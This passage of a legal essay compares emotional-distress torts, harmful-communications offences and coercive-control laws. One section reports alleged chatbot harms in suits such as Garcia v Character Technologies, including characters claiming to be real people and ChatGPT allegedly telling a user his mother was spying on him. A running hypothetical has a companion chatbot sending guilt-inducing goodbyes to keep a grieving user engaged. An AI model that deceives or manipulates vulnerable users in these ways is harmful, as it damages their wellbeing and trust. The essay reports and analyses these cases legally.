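Harris lost the money on appeal. The first appeal court considered the conduct outrageous but found too little evidence that it had caused his distress. Harris had been seeing a doctor about his nerves for six years, had trouble with other supervisors, and had separated from his wife for two weeks before the mockery began. Maryland's highest court did not decide whether the conduct was outrageous or had caused his distress, because it held that Harris had not proved severe distress, which required a "severely disabling emotional response". He had seen his doctor once during the five months of mockery and received the same treatment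 as before, and nobody had shown how much worse his stutter had become.

The court applied its own rule faithfully, but the result is hard to defend. Jones knew about Harris's weakness, had power over him and used both for months. Harris lost either because he coped too well or because his lawyers presented too little evidence of his suffering. Grey's observation that courts largely presume harm in IIED cases did not hold in Maryland. The state did not soon relax the rule. Baroody (1986), in *Casenotes*, discusses a later Maryland decision that distress "capable of healing itself" is not enough.

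### England and Canada

English law limits the claim in other ways. The pianist James Rhodes had written a memoir that described the sexual abuse he suffered as a child and its effects on him. Lawyers acting for his young son tried to stop publication, arguing that the book would harm the boy, who, according to UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2015), had diagnoses including Asperger's syndrome and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. The Court of Appeal temporarily banned "graphic" accounts of the abuse. In *Rhodes v OPO*, the Supreme Court lifted the ban and set out three elements:

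- the defendant directed words or conduct at the claimant without justification or reasonable excuse;
- the defendant actually intended to cause physical harm or severe distress;
- the claimant suffered physical harm or a recognised psychiatric illness.

The court thought these limits were probably enough, so it did not adopt an outrageousness test. It also excluded recklessness and abolished imputed intention. Mrs Wilkinson would now have to prove that Downton meant to cause her severe distress, and not just to amuse his friends. An article published by Oxford University Press (2015) criticised this definition of intention as so narrow that conduct would rarely meet it unless it was also criminal.

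The judges found it hard to imagine liability for speech that was not deceptive, threatening or possibly abusive. It is usually easier to decide whether a statement was false than whether it was outrageous, so English law gives speakers better notice of what could make them liable. But the diagnosis requirement would defeat Harris's claim, as Maryland's rule did, and the requirement of actual intention means that companies that ignore the harm they cause are not liable.

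Canadian courts require flagrant or outrageous conduct, calculated to produce harm, that results in a "visible and provable illness". Unlike the English courts, they have continued to impute intention where severe distress was foreseeable. In a 1984 case, a credit union employee won after her employer harassed her, falsely accused her of theft and dismissed her.

The illness requirement now looks out of place, since *Saadati* allows compensation for negligently caused mental injury without a diagnosis. If judges read "provable illness" strictly, someone tormented on purpose must meet a harder test than the victim of a careless driver. One Canadian court has also said that the claim does not capture coercive control.

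### Proposals for reform

Fraker would drop the severity element. A court would instead ask whether the conduct was enough to cause severe distress, much as courts in assault cases ask whether a threat was enough to put someone in fear. The claim would become "harassment". Under that rule, the Maryland judges would have had to decide whether five months of mockery was outrageous, the question they avoided. Fraker says the proposal would not widen liability, but it would surely help people like Harris.

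Crump prefers to narrow the claim. He agrees that severity is a poor limit, because nobody can measure it and a skilful claimant can fake it. He would remove recklessness as a ground for liability and bar IIED claims between employers and employees, spouses, or professionals and clients where they overlap with more established claims. That would reduce duplicate litigation, but in these relationships one person often has power over the other and knows their weaknesses.

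Theis thinks the law should protect peace of mind only when the distress concerns something the law already protects, such as physical safety, property or relationships with others. His example is parents who sued their daughter for sending wedding invitations in their name when they disapproved of the match. They may have been very upset, but the law gives parents no right to stop people thinking that they approve. On this view the law should not generally compensate wounded dignity, so Harris would probably lose again. Theis admits that applying the rule to racist abuse like that in *Alcorn* would seem hardhearted.

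Fraker's proposal suits manipulation best of the three because it doesn't require the victim to have suffered severe distress. But it leaves the outrageousness test circular and makes the whole claim depend on it.

Nobody in this debate offers good figures on how often claimants win. Fraker reports that American courts routinely describe the claim as disfavoured, and *Wilkinson v Downton Revisited* (2015) notes that English claimants have rarely succeeded. These are informed impressions, and they leave out claims that settle privately.

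### Suits against chatbot makers

The claim has had little success in the best-known chatbot case. Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character.AI, an app on which people talk to invented characters. He became attached to a chatbot based on a character from *Game of Thrones*, withdrew from his family and gave up basketball. In February 2024 he killed himself moments after exchanging messages with it. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which makes the app, along with its founders and Google.

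In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal court in Florida decided in May 2025 which of Garcia's claims could proceed, assuming her allegations were true. It dismissed the IIED claim and did not allow her to redraft it. The judge held that Florida courts typically require offensive physical contact for conduct to count as outrageous, and Garcia's son, Sewell, had talked to the chatbot only through electronic devices. The judge added that even if the conduct was outrageous, the company had directed it at Sewell and not at Garcia, who was not present.

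The point about physical contact matters more for other cases, because it would rule out almost any claim based on chatbot messages. It also fits poorly with the history of this tort, since Downton never touched Mrs Wilkinson. Courts in other states need not follow it. The point about the mother is narrower, and it would not apply to a living user who sued over messages she received.

Garcia's other main claims survived:

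- **Product liability.** The judge treated the app as a product so far as the harm came from its design, such as the lack of age checks and the characters' human mannerisms, and not from the ideas in the conversations.
- **Negligence.** By releasing the app, the companies had allegedly created a foreseeable risk that they were in a position to control.
- **Failure to warn.** Garcia said that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the dangers.
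- **Deceptive trade practices.** Many characters allegedly insisted that they were real people.

The judge was also not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury heard the case. Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, a survey of court records published by an app company, reports that the Character.AI settlements ended in dismissals in October 2026 and that Character.AI is in bankruptcy proceedings. As of 25 October 2026, Moen found no court that had held a chatbot company liable for a death or injury, and counted *Garcia* as the only substantive ruling.

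Rulings in 2026 have mostly concerned procedure. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly told him that she was spying on him and had tried to kill him. In April a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause one of the resulting suits against OpenAI, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The judge was deciding whether to wait for a related state court case, not whether OpenAI was at fault.

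Lawyers now tend to plead the kinds of claim that survived in *Garcia*. The Soelberg suit alleges negligence, failure to warn and unfair competition (The Answer San Diego, *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, are suing OpenAI for wrongful death, product liability and negligence, according to ThePrint. A North Carolina couple have brought a product liability suit over Google's Gemini on school laptops (Law360, *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*). In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal organisation that represents families, announced three more suits accusing OpenAI of negligence. States are suing too, and Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, expects Florida's case against OpenAI to be a model for other plaintiffs.

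These theories let a claimant argue about design and reasonable care without proving outrage. Lawyers may also prefer them because of insurance. Crump notes that ordinary personal liability insurance covers negligence but not intentional wrongs, which gives lawyers a reason to plead negligence even when the conduct was deliberate.

Causation remains difficult to prove under any of them. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's response to the Raine family, which was that Adam had shown serious risk factors for years before he used ChatGPT and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The first Maryland court to hear an appeal in Harris's case accepted a similar argument about his nerves.

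Most of these suits also involve a death or a suicide attempt. They avoid the old restrictions on claims for emotional harm because someone was physically harmed, so even many wins would not establish that a company must pay for distress alone.

### The bereaved woman's claim

In the illness variant, the woman's depression would probably count as severe distress in a state that follows section 46. She would have the same difficulty proving causation as in negligence.

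A jury would not call one goodnight message outrageous, but it might reach a different view after reading a hundred of them, along with the remarks about her sister and evidence that the company knew how such messages affected grieving users. Her disclosures to the chatbot would help show that the company knew she was especially susceptible. But if no employee had read the chat log, it is unclear whether a court would treat its contents as known to the company.

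A product manager who orders guilt-inducing goodbyes intends to cause guilt, which is much milder than severe distress, so the claim would probably fail in England even if a judge accepted that "I will be lonely" was a deception. In most American states, recklessness would be enough, and internal test results would be the best evidence of it. In Florida, the lack of physical contact might still defeat the claim.

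The happy woman in the basic case has no claim in any of these places, because she is not distressed. Fraker's version would not require her to be, but it would still require messages sufficient to cause severe distress, and these usually are not. A guilty feeling at bedtime goes away if she stays and talks, which is what the company wants. The claim of the woman who ignores the messages fails for the same reason.

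Her sister may be the most unhappy person in the basic case. Theis counts relationships with others among the interests that the law should protect, so in principle the sister's distress is the kind the law should address. But the company directed its messages at someone else while the sister was not there, and that would defeat her claim under the reasoning in *Garcia*.

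## Offences of causing distress by speech

Some legislatures have gone beyond civil claims and made causing distress with a message a crime or a matter for a regulator. These laws do not require proof of illness or outrageous conduct, so they have to define how much distress makes a message unlawful. New Zealand, Australia and England each use different wording. American courts have struck down some such laws for restricting too much speech.

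### New Zealand and *Police v B*

Section 22 of New Zealand's *Harmful Digital Communications Act 2015* combines a conduct test with an effect test. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant posted something intending to harm the victim, that the post would harm an ordinary reasonable person in the victim's position, and that it did harm the victim. Harm means "serious emotional distress", which the Act does not define further. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

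New Zealand's Law Commission expected little trouble with proof, because most of the messages in question would clearly distress any reasonable person. *Case Note* (Harvey, 2017), written by a retired judge, describes a much harder case, the first to test the section. In August 2015 a man who had separated from his wife threatened to post photographs of her online unless she stopped seeing other men. He then created a Facebook page under a name close to hers, with pictures of her partly undressed and links to pornographic sites. A friend found the page and sent her a screenshot.

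The wife testified that she was "very upset for a long time", angry and anxious, and felt unfit to work for a few days. The friend called her "very shocked" and "very depressed". The defence did not challenge most of this.

Judge Doherty dismissed the charge in November 2016, before the defence had called any evidence. He found enough evidence that the man had meant to cause serious distress and, by a narrow margin, that the post would seriously distress a reasonable person in the wife's position. But he thought her own distress fell short of "serious". He wanted more detail about her feelings, any physical symptoms and how long they had lasted, or else an expert's opinion.

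In *Police v B* (2017), Justice Downs of the High Court held that Doherty had wrongly considered each description of the complainant's feelings in isolation. The evidence as a whole, in the context of the threats and the intimate pictures, could support a finding of serious emotional distress. Downs told judges to consider the intensity, duration, manifestation and context of the distress, and described the assessment as "part fact, part value-judgment". He sent the case back to Doherty, who reviewed all the evidence together in May 2017 and dismissed the charge again.

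Downs decided that the evidence could prove serious distress, and Doherty decided that it had not done so beyond reasonable doubt. These were slightly different questions, but both judges had the same largely undisputed testimony and differed over how to apply the word "serious". Like Harris in Maryland, the wife had described her suffering too briefly.

Harvey also sees a danger in the High Court's approach. If a judge uses a reasonable person's likely reaction to help decide whether this victim was seriously distressed, the requirement of actual harm may become redundant.

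Prosecutors have won other cases under section 22. One defendant had sent his daughter voice recordings threatening to slit her throat. Another told the court that his messages were "business banter", but the District Court of New Zealand (2023) rejected that explanation.

In 2022 the New Zealand Parliament created a separate offence of posting an intimate image without the subject's consent. Prosecutors must prove that the poster knew there was no consent or was reckless about it, but they don't have to prove an intention to harm or any distress. A court could now convict someone who did what this husband did without proof that his wife was distressed. Parliament didn't need a distress threshold for this offence because it could describe the wrongful conduct precisely.

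### Australia's ordinary emotional reactions

Under Australia's Online Safety Act 2021, a regulator called the eSafety Commissioner can order the removal of online abuse aimed at an adult. The abuse must seem intended to cause serious harm, which includes serious harm to mental health. The Act counts "serious distress" as such harm but excludes "mere ordinary emotional reactions such as those of only distress, grief, fear or anger".

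Distress therefore appears on both sides of the line. The distinction can't depend on whether the reaction is normal in the circumstances, because terror is a normal reaction to a hundred strangers threatening to come to your house, and the worse the abuse, the more normal a severe reaction becomes. It could depend on how intense the reaction is, but the word "serious" already covers that. Officials can take the exclusion as a warning not to set the bar too low, but it doesn't help them place a borderline case. Psychology doesn't supply the line either, because, as Osman points out in *Laws are introduced globally to reduce ‘psychological harm’ online*, there is no standard measure of psychological harm.

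Under the scheme, officials ask whether an ordinary reasonable person would conclude that the poster probably intended serious harm, and whether such a person in the target's position would find the post menacing, harassing or offensive. They don't have to measure anyone's distress, which is largely why the scheme is workable.

In 2024 the Commissioner ordered the social network X to remove a post in which Chris Elston, a Canadian campaigner, called a transgender man in Australia a woman and attacked his appointment to a World Health Organization panel. A tribunal cancelled the order in July 2025 because it was not satisfied that an ordinary reasonable person would conclude that Elston had intended serious harm. Because the case could be decided on intention, the tribunal did not need to decide what counts as more than ordinary distress.

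### England's abandoned offence

England already had two offences that depended mainly on the content of a message. The Malicious Communications Act 1988 covers indecent or grossly offensive messages sent to cause distress or anxiety, and the Communications Act 2003 covers similar messages on public networks. In *Modernising Communications Offences* (2021), the Law Commission argued that indecency and offensiveness are poor measures of harm. Consensual sexting may be indecent without hurting anyone. A message can also cause harm without being indecent or offensive. The charity Refuge told the Commission that abusers had sent women photographs of the front door of the secret address they had fled to.

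The Commission proposed a new offence with three elements:

- the message was likely to cause at least serious distress to someone likely to see it;
- the sender intended to cause such harm;
- the sender had no reasonable excuse.

"Likely" meant a real or substantial risk. Unlike in New Zealand, the offence did not require anyone to suffer distress. The Commission reasoned that people should be able to tell, when they press send, whether they are committing a crime, and that a sender is no less to blame if the recipient is not distressed.

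The Commission also rejected a reasonable person test. If the reasonable person shares few of the recipient's characteristics, the test brings back the universal standard of offensiveness that the reform was meant to remove, while if they share all of them, it adds nothing to asking whether this recipient was likely to be distressed. This argument is good where the sender intends harm, but it would be weaker where a company sends the same message to a million people and knows little about most of them.

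Some critics thought the threshold was too low, and others worried that it would be too high. English PEN, which campaigns for writers' freedom, wanted the offence to require a recognised medical condition, because it feared that courts could not assess distress without clinical standards. The Commission replied that this would legalise many messages that badly disrupt people's lives. Alisdair Gillespie, a law professor, warned that prosecutors would rarely use the offence if the New Zealand case set the standard. In its consultation paper, the Commission had suggested that several days of intense distress, with sleeplessness, loss of appetite or crying spells, would probably be enough. That is more concrete than the word "serious" alone, but it describes reactions that have already happened, while the offence concerned likely ones.

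The Commission had first proposed to cover people who were merely aware that a message might cause serious distress. Free speech groups objected that anyone who argues about a controversial subject knows that someone may be upset. The final proposal therefore required intention. But the Commission made this change assuming that the planned Online Safety Bill would make platforms deal with some harmful content that was legal. It wrote that without such duties, the criminal law "would have to step into the void".

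The government accepted the proposal in February 2022 and put it in the bill. The Free Speech Union had called the concept of psychological harm "too vague, subjective and open to interpretation", and in July the Conservative politician Kemi Badenoch objected to "legislating for hurt feelings". In *The New Harmful Communications Offence and the Online Safety Bill*, the charitable foundation Carnegie UK argued that the threshold was far above hurt feelings, and that deleting the clause would leave a lower threshold in force.

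In November 2022 the government deleted the offence anyway, citing the risk to legitimate speech. It also dropped the platforms' duties over legal but harmful content for adults, which the Commission had relied on when it narrowed the offence. The old offences of sending grossly offensive or indecent messages remained in force. Carnegie UK was right about the consequence, since "grossly offensive" is at least as subjective as "serious distress" and does not require that harm be likely.

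Parliament kept a narrower proposal, which became section 179 of the Online Safety Act 2023 and has been in force since 31 January 2024. Under that section, a person commits an offence by sending information they know to be false, intending it to cause "non-trivial psychological or physical harm" to a likely audience, without a reasonable excuse. The intended harm can be much milder than serious distress, and it need not be likely or occur. The offence is limited mainly by the requirement that the sender know the information is false.

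The best-known uses of section 179 have concerned public rumours. During the riots of August 2024, a man in Derby livestreamed himself on TikTok pretending to flee a violent mob. He pleaded guilty and was jailed for three months. Police also arrested a Cheshire businesswoman who had repeated a false name for the man who had killed three girls in Southport, adding "if this is true". They later dropped the case for lack of evidence. Her post was false, but under section 179 prosecutors would have had to prove that she knew it was. The offence also does not cover the front-door photograph, however cruel the sender's purpose, because the picture is genuine.

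### Vagueness and overbreadth in American law

In the United States, the First Amendment protects much speech that hurts people. *Hustler v Falwell* (1988) concerned a magazine's parody advertisement in which the preacher Jerry Falwell described drunken incest with his mother. A jury decided that nobody would take it as fact but awarded him $200,000 for emotional distress. The US Supreme Court unanimously overturned the award. It held that a public figure cannot recover damages for distress caused by a publication without proving that it contained a false statement of fact, and that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. The judges worried that jurors asked to decide what is outrageous would punish views they disliked.

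*Snyder v Phelps* (2011) extended protection to speech that hurt a private person. Members of the Westboro Baptist Church picketed near the funeral of a marine killed in Iraq, with signs such as "Thank God for Dead Soldiers". A jury awarded the marine's father millions of dollars, but the Supreme Court ruled against him by eight votes to one because the signs addressed matters of public concern and the picketers stood on public land. The decision gives much less protection to a cruel private message.

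State courts have applied the First Amendment to criminal statutes too. In *State v Bishop* (2016), a North Carolina high school student had posted insulting comments about a classmate on Facebook. State law made it a crime to post "private, personal, or sexual information" about a minor with intent to "intimidate or torment". Prosecutors took "torment" to include annoying someone. The state's highest court struck the provision down because it restricted speech based on its content and went much further than protecting children required. The court objected that the offence did not require the victim to suffer any injury or even know about the post, although the English Law Commission had regarded not having to prove harm as an advantage.

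In *People v Relerford* (2017), a man had sent unwanted messages to a woman at a radio station where he had been an intern, and had posted about her on Facebook. Illinois stalking laws made it a crime to communicate repeatedly to or about someone when the speaker should have known that this would cause a reasonable person emotional distress. The state's Supreme Court struck down that part of the laws. As an example of whom it could cover, the court described someone who complains at several town meetings about a local business owner's pollution and calls for a boycott.

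These rulings involve two different objections, vagueness and overbreadth. A law is vague if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, which also leaves police and juries free to decide for themselves. A law is overbroad if it forbids a substantial amount of protected speech, even if its terms are clear. For example, a ban on "upsetting messages" is vague, while a ban on telling anyone that a relative has died is clear but overbroad. The Illinois court relied on overbreadth, and the North Carolina court was also mainly concerned with how much speech the law covered. The concern in *Hustler* about jurors' tastes is closer to vagueness.

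If a state punished companies for "distressing" chatbot replies, a company could object that the law was too vague. That objection rests on the right to fair notice, so the company could raise it whether or not the replies count as speech. Overbreadth would matter only if the law restricted protected speech, either the company's own or speech that users have a right to hear. The judge in *Garcia* left open whether a chatbot's output is speech.

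The constitutional doctrines of vagueness and overbreadth do not apply to a private developer's own rule for its model, but a vague or overbroad rule would still cause problems. Two people grading the same reply under a vague rule will give it different marks, and an overbroad rule may lead the chatbot to refuse to explain to a patient that a scan result suggests cancer.

### A truthful message that ends a relationship

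Suppose a man texts his partner of six years, "It's over. I met someone else in March and I don't love you any more." The message is true. She barely eats for a fortnight and takes a month off work. Her distress is serious by the measures that Justice Downs and the English Law Commission suggested.

He would probably commit no offence in New Zealand, because he wanted to leave and not to hurt her. He might commit one if he added a list of her failings, all true and chosen to hurt her. The Act covers information about the victim "whether truthful or untruthful", so truth is only one factor for the judge to consider, and section 22 has no exception for a reasonable excuse. A prosecution seems unlikely, but the wording does not rule it out.

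The Law Commission's proposal had such an exception, and a body of lawyers who advise magistrates tested it on almost this example. They thought a message saying only "it's over" was safe, because people are entitled to end relationships. In their view, a message listing the partner's failings was "sailing close to the wind", although the same words spoken at home would probably not be criminal. The Commission's general answer was that prosecutors would have to disprove any reasonable excuse beyond reasonable doubt, so marginal cases would tend to favour the sender.

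Section 179 gives the clearest result because a true message can't break it, even if it is crueller than a false one. Someone who writes "I never loved you", knowing that it is false and wanting to hurt the recipient, may commit an offence. The older English offence could still apply to a true message if it was grossly offensive.

If a man sends a woman a text that breaks her heart, her heartbreak is a typical ordinary emotional reaction in Australia, and an order to remove a message she has already read would do little for her. Under the Illinois provision, before the court struck it down, a second text explaining the first might have made him guilty of a crime, because he should have known that both would distress her.

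A plain message and a cruel one may hurt the recipient equally, so the law can distinguish them only by the sender's purpose and reasons, not by a threshold of distress.

The chatbot's goodnight messages are even harder to bring under these laws, because the company does not want to make the bereaved woman miserable. Their effect also builds up over months, while each of the three national laws can apply to a single message. The Law Commission set its threshold at serious distress partly because one message can be enough. English harassment law accepts ordinary distress but requires a course of conduct.

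## Coercive control as a crime

In *Coercive Control* (2007), the American sociologist Evan Stark argued that the law misses most domestic abuse because police and courts examine one incident at a time. *Learning Lessons from the Criminalisation of Coercive and Controlling Behaviour* (Barlow and Walklate, 2025) quotes Stark's definition, in which men dominate individual women by combining repeated physical abuse with "intimidation, isolation and control". A man might decide what his partner wears, take her wages and time her trips to the shops. Most of these acts are legal on their own, and the assaults may leave only bruises. Officers who come to the house during an argument about a late dinner don't see that the lateness broke one of the rules the woman has lived under for years.

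Stark thought the main harm was the loss of liberty, so he saw the abuse as more like hostage-taking than assault. Since 2015 several legislatures have tried to turn this theory into an offence. All require a pattern of behaviour, but they differ on whether the victim must have been frightened or distressed. The offences are gender-neutral, although Stark thought the abusers were almost always men.

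### Five offences

| Offence | Must harm occur? | Mental state | Is conduct listed? | Relationships | Special defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales (2015) | Yes: fear of violence at least twice, or serious alarm or distress that disrupts daily life | Knew, or ought to have known, that the effect would be serious | Not in the Act | Current and former partners, relatives, parents of the same child | Reasonable behaviour, believed to be in the victim's best interests; not available for fear of violence |
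| Ireland (2018) | Yes, and it must also have been likely | Acted knowingly | No | Current and former partners | None |
| Scotland (2018) | No, only likely | Intention or recklessness about harm | The Act lists effects, such as isolation | Current and former partners | Behaviour was reasonable |
| New South Wales (in force 2024) | No, only likely | Intention to coerce or control | Yes, as examples | Current and former partners | Behaviour was reasonable |
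| Canada (passed 2026, in force by June 2028) | No | Intention, knowledge or recklessness about making the partner believe her safety is threatened | Yes, but the list is open-ended | Current and former partners | None |

Section 76 of the *Serious Crime Act 2015* covers repeated or continuous behaviour that is "controlling or coercive" and has a "serious effect" on the victim. Prosecutors don't need the psychiatric diagnosis that was missing in *Dhaliwal*. They can prove a serious effect by showing either that the victim feared violence on at least two occasions, or that she suffered serious alarm or distress that had a substantial adverse effect on her usual day-to-day activities. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) guidance, *Controlling or Coercive Behaviour in an Intimate or Family Relationship*, gives examples of such effects, including worsening health, giving up a social life and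 changing jobs.

A defendant can be guilty without intending a serious effect if a reasonable person with the same information would have known that the effect would be serious. This standard is close to negligence. A defendant charged under the distress route can argue that he believed he was acting in the victim's best interests and that his behaviour was reasonable. If there is enough evidence to raise that defence, prosecutors must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

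Wiener (2022), in *The Serious Crime Act 2015, s 76*, traces the distress route to a stalking offence that Parliament created in 2012. The Home Office's examples of how stalking disrupts a victim's life included changing her route to work, moving house and improving her security. People do these things to avoid a stranger or an ex-partner. A woman who lives with her abuser can't avoid him by taking a different route to work, and her routine may hardly change because he has been setting it for years.

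Wiener thinks it was a mistake to define the offence by the victim's response. The government already had an alternative in its 2012 working definition of domestic abuse, which described controlling behaviour as acts designed to make a person subordinate or dependent. The definition borrowed from a consultation response that Stark had helped to draft. It had no legal force, and Parliament did not use it in section 76.

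Ireland's offence, in the Domestic Violence Act 2018, follows the English model closely. The prosecutor must prove that the defendant acted "knowingly and persistently", that the behaviour had a serious effect, and that a reasonable person would consider such an effect likely. Fear of violence on a single occasion counts as a serious effect.

Scottish prosecutors must prove that harm was likely, but not that it occurred. Under the Act, psychological harm includes fear, alarm and distress. If the behaviour was not violent, threatening or intimidating, prosecutors must also show that it had a purpose or likely effect listed in the Act, such as isolating a partner or restricting her freedom of action. Stark called the Scottish Act a "gold standard", and Wiener recommends it as a model for reform in England.

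New South Wales also uses a reasonable person test, but prosecutors must prove more about the defendant's state of mind. Under section 54D of its Crimes Act, the defendant must have intended the course of conduct to coerce or control their partner, so recklessness isn't enough. The suggested jury direction in the Judicial Commission of NSW's *Abusive behaviour towards intimate partners* explains that to coerce means to restrain or compel, and to control means to dominate or direct. The jury can infer the intention from what the defendant did, and need not find that each act was intended to coerce or control by itself. The conduct must be likely to cause either fear of violence or a serious adverse impact on the partner's capacity for ordinary activities. Unlike the English distress route, the second doesn't require distress.

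Canada's coercive control offence concerns safety. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-16* (2026) explains that a pattern can consist of violence, sexual coercion or other conduct that a partner could reasonably be expected to see as a threat to someone's physical or psychological safety. Parliament of Canada's *Bill C-332* (2024), an almost identical bill that never became law, lists this other conduct in detail, including threats of suicide and control of a partner's movements, money, work, clothes, diet, medication and religious expression.

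Unusually for this field, the 2026 law requires courts to consider whether the accused manipulated a partner by targeting her vulnerabilities when deciding what she could reasonably be expected to believe. Department of Justice Canada's *Protecting Victims Act* (2026) says the coercive control provisions will start within two years of royal assent (18 June 2026), to leave time for training.

Maximum sentences range from five years in England and Ireland to 14 in Scotland. In Australia, Tasmania made emotional abuse of a partner an offence in 2004, and Queensland's coercive control offence, in force since May 2025, also covers relatives and informal carers. In the United States, California and Connecticut mainly address coercive control through civil law, by allowing judges to consider it when they issue protective orders.

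### A victim who says she was never distressed

Suppose a husband has spent three years cutting his wife off from her friends. He takes her wages, checks her phone and tells her when to be home. He has never hit or threatened her. A colleague calls the police, and the wife tells them that she was never frightened or upset, because going along with him was easier than arguing.

If the wife's account is true, the charge fails in England. Losing her friends could count as a substantial adverse effect, but the Act requires serious alarm or distress to have caused it. The CPS warns prosecutors that victims may not recognise abuse, and may seem to consent to it as a way of coping. A diary or the colleague's testimony might persuade a jury that she was distressed after all. But if the jurors think she may be telling the truth, they must acquit. If her account is true, the Irish offence does not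 cover her case either.

A Scottish jury could convict the husband. The effects listed in the offence include isolation and control over daily life, and the jurors could decide that three years of this would probably distress someone in the wife's position. Her evidence that she wasn't distressed would be relevant but not decisive.

The case is simplest in New South Wales, if prosecutors can prove that the man meant to control the woman. A woman without money or friends has lost much of her capacity for ordinary activities, regardless of how she feels about it. Of the five offences, the New South Wales one comes closest to treating lost liberty as the harm.

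The Canadian result is hard to predict. The husband has made no threats, so prosecutors would have to argue that his conduct could be expected to make his wife believe her psychological safety was threatened. The offence does not define psychological safety. If the term means roughly freedom from domination, the husband is probably guilty, but if it means freedom from serious mental harm, he may not be.

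The English effect test limits the scope of a broad offence. Solicitors Hardcastle and Atkinson point out in *A reflection on 10 years of the offence* that section 76 had to be broad, and that the effect on the victim is often what limits it. The rule in Scotland and New South Wales may seem better, since the husband behaved equally badly whether or not his wife was distressed. But legislators who drop the effect test need another limit, such as the intention to control in New South Wales. Otherwise the offence could cover a couple who have agreed that one of them manages the money.

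### Recorded offences, charges and convictions

Use of the English offence has grown quickly from a low base. Police in England and Wales recorded 4,246 offences in the year to March 2017 and 43,774 in the year to March 2023, according to Office for National Statistics figures that Barlow and Walklate cite. CPS's *Rise in coercive control charges marks a decade of progress* counts offences that reached a first court hearing:

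| Year | Charges |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 198 |
| 2018 | 1,165 |
| 2020 | 1,347 |
| 2022 | 2,424 |
| 2023 | 3,729 |
| 2024 | 4,955 |
| January–June 2025 | 3,149 |

These figures measure what police and prosecutors do, so they can rise without any change in the amount of abuse. Coercive control offences recorded in the year to March 2023 made up about 3% of the 1.4 million domestic abuse cases that police recorded that year. Prosecutors brought roughly one charge for every 12 to 18 recorded offences, depending on whether one uses the 2022 or the 2023 charges. The ratio is imprecise because the two sources cover different periods and a charge often comes long after the report.

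Conviction rates are harder to work out. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) warns against comparing CPS figures with the Ministry of Justice's court data. The ministry usually counts only the most serious offence in a case, so a man convicted of both rape and coercive control will normally appear under rape. A defendant convicted of a lesser offence than the one originally charged appears under the lesser offence. Dividing the ministry's convictions by the CPS's charges would therefore understate the conviction rate for coercive control.

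In three studies with three English forces between 2016 and 2023, Barlow and Walklate examined why police use the offence so little. In the first force, coercive control accounted for 156 of almost 19,000 domestic abuse cases over 18 months. They compared those cases with 156 domestic cases recorded as actual bodily harm, and judged that officers could or should have recorded coercive control in at least 87% of the bodily harm cases that involved intimate partners.

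In the second study, 198 frontline officers answered a survey about two scenarios, one with a physical assault and one with continuing coercive control. They were more likely to rate the assault as high risk and to say they would arrest the attacker. One officer admitted to having "total tunnel vision" about physical violence, and another said that colleagues were scared of the coercive control offence because they didn't know what it was.

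By the third study, in 2022–23, officers understood patterns better, but immediate physical danger still strongly influenced whether they made an arrest. Training helps to some extent. Barlow and Walklate cite research by Brennan and colleagues, who found that arrests for coercive control rose by 41% in forces that had received the training. These arrests were still a small share of all domestic abuse arrests.

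Most of these findings concern how police apply the definition, not the definition itself. An officer who never asks about money or friends will miss coercive control under any of the five laws. In many of the files in the first study, the recorded reason for closing the case was "one word against the other". But officers can miss evidence by not interviewing friends and relatives, according to research by Bettinson and colleagues that Barlow and Walklate cite.

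Some officers also seem to have misunderstood the law. One complained of having to prove the suspect's "mental mindset" and what he was trying to do, but under section 76 it is enough that he ought to have known the effect of his behaviour. Another officer raised a difficulty that does come from the statute. A man who puts a tracker on his partner's car can say that he was worried about her safety, and prosecutors may then have to disprove the best-interests defence, although that defence also requires the tracking to have been reasonable.

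Burman and colleagues, in a 2024 study that Barlow and Walklate summarise, found low use of the Scottish offence too, which suggests that England's effect test isn't the main reason for the low numbers there. Scottish police understood domestic abuse better than before the Act, but they still had difficulty treating it as a pattern. Better wording therefore probably won't produce many more prosecutions unless police work also changes. The wording can still matter, because a case like that of the wife who denies distress can succeed in Scotland and fail in England.

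The New South Wales offence covers only behaviour since 1 July 2024. No one could be charged until they had engaged in a course of conduct after that date, so a low number of early charges would be weak evidence about the offence's design.

### Measuring coercive control in a survey

Police figures leave out people who never contact the police. The ONS tries to count them through the Crime Survey for England and Wales, which asks people about their experiences, including those they didn't report. Interviewers hand respondents a tablet so they can answer questions about abuse in private. The survey covers only private households, so it misses people in care homes and student halls.

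From April 2023, the ONS tested new questions on domestic abuse in a split-sample trial, in which some respondents answered the old questions and others answered the new ones over the same period. Comparing similar groups helped the ONS distinguish the effect of the new wording from a real change in abuse, which would have been impossible if it had simply replaced the old questions. Each version had fewer respondents, which made the estimates less precise, and the ONS advised caution with the figures for the years to March 2024 and March 2025. It concluded that the new questions measured domestic abuse better and adopted them from April 2025.

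The trial did not produce a count of coercive control. The ONS (2025) said in reply to a freedom of information request that it publishes an estimate for non-physical abuse but no single measure of controlling or coercive behaviour, because the survey can't capture everything needed to match the offence. It had been working on such a measure since at least 2019.

The elements of section 76 help to explain the difficulty. A survey respondent can say that her partner took her wages, perhaps how often, whether she was distressed, and what she stopped doing as a result. But she can't report what he ought to have known, or whether a jury would find his behaviour reasonable. The Scottish definition would be no easier to survey, because its reasonable person test requires somebody else to judge her answers, whereas an effect test at least depends on something she has experienced.

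The ONS did not relabel its figure for non-physical abuse as coercive control. The relabelled figure would have been convenient for politicians, but it would have included isolated insults and probably missed some patterns that involve violence.

### Over-reach, backfire and testimony

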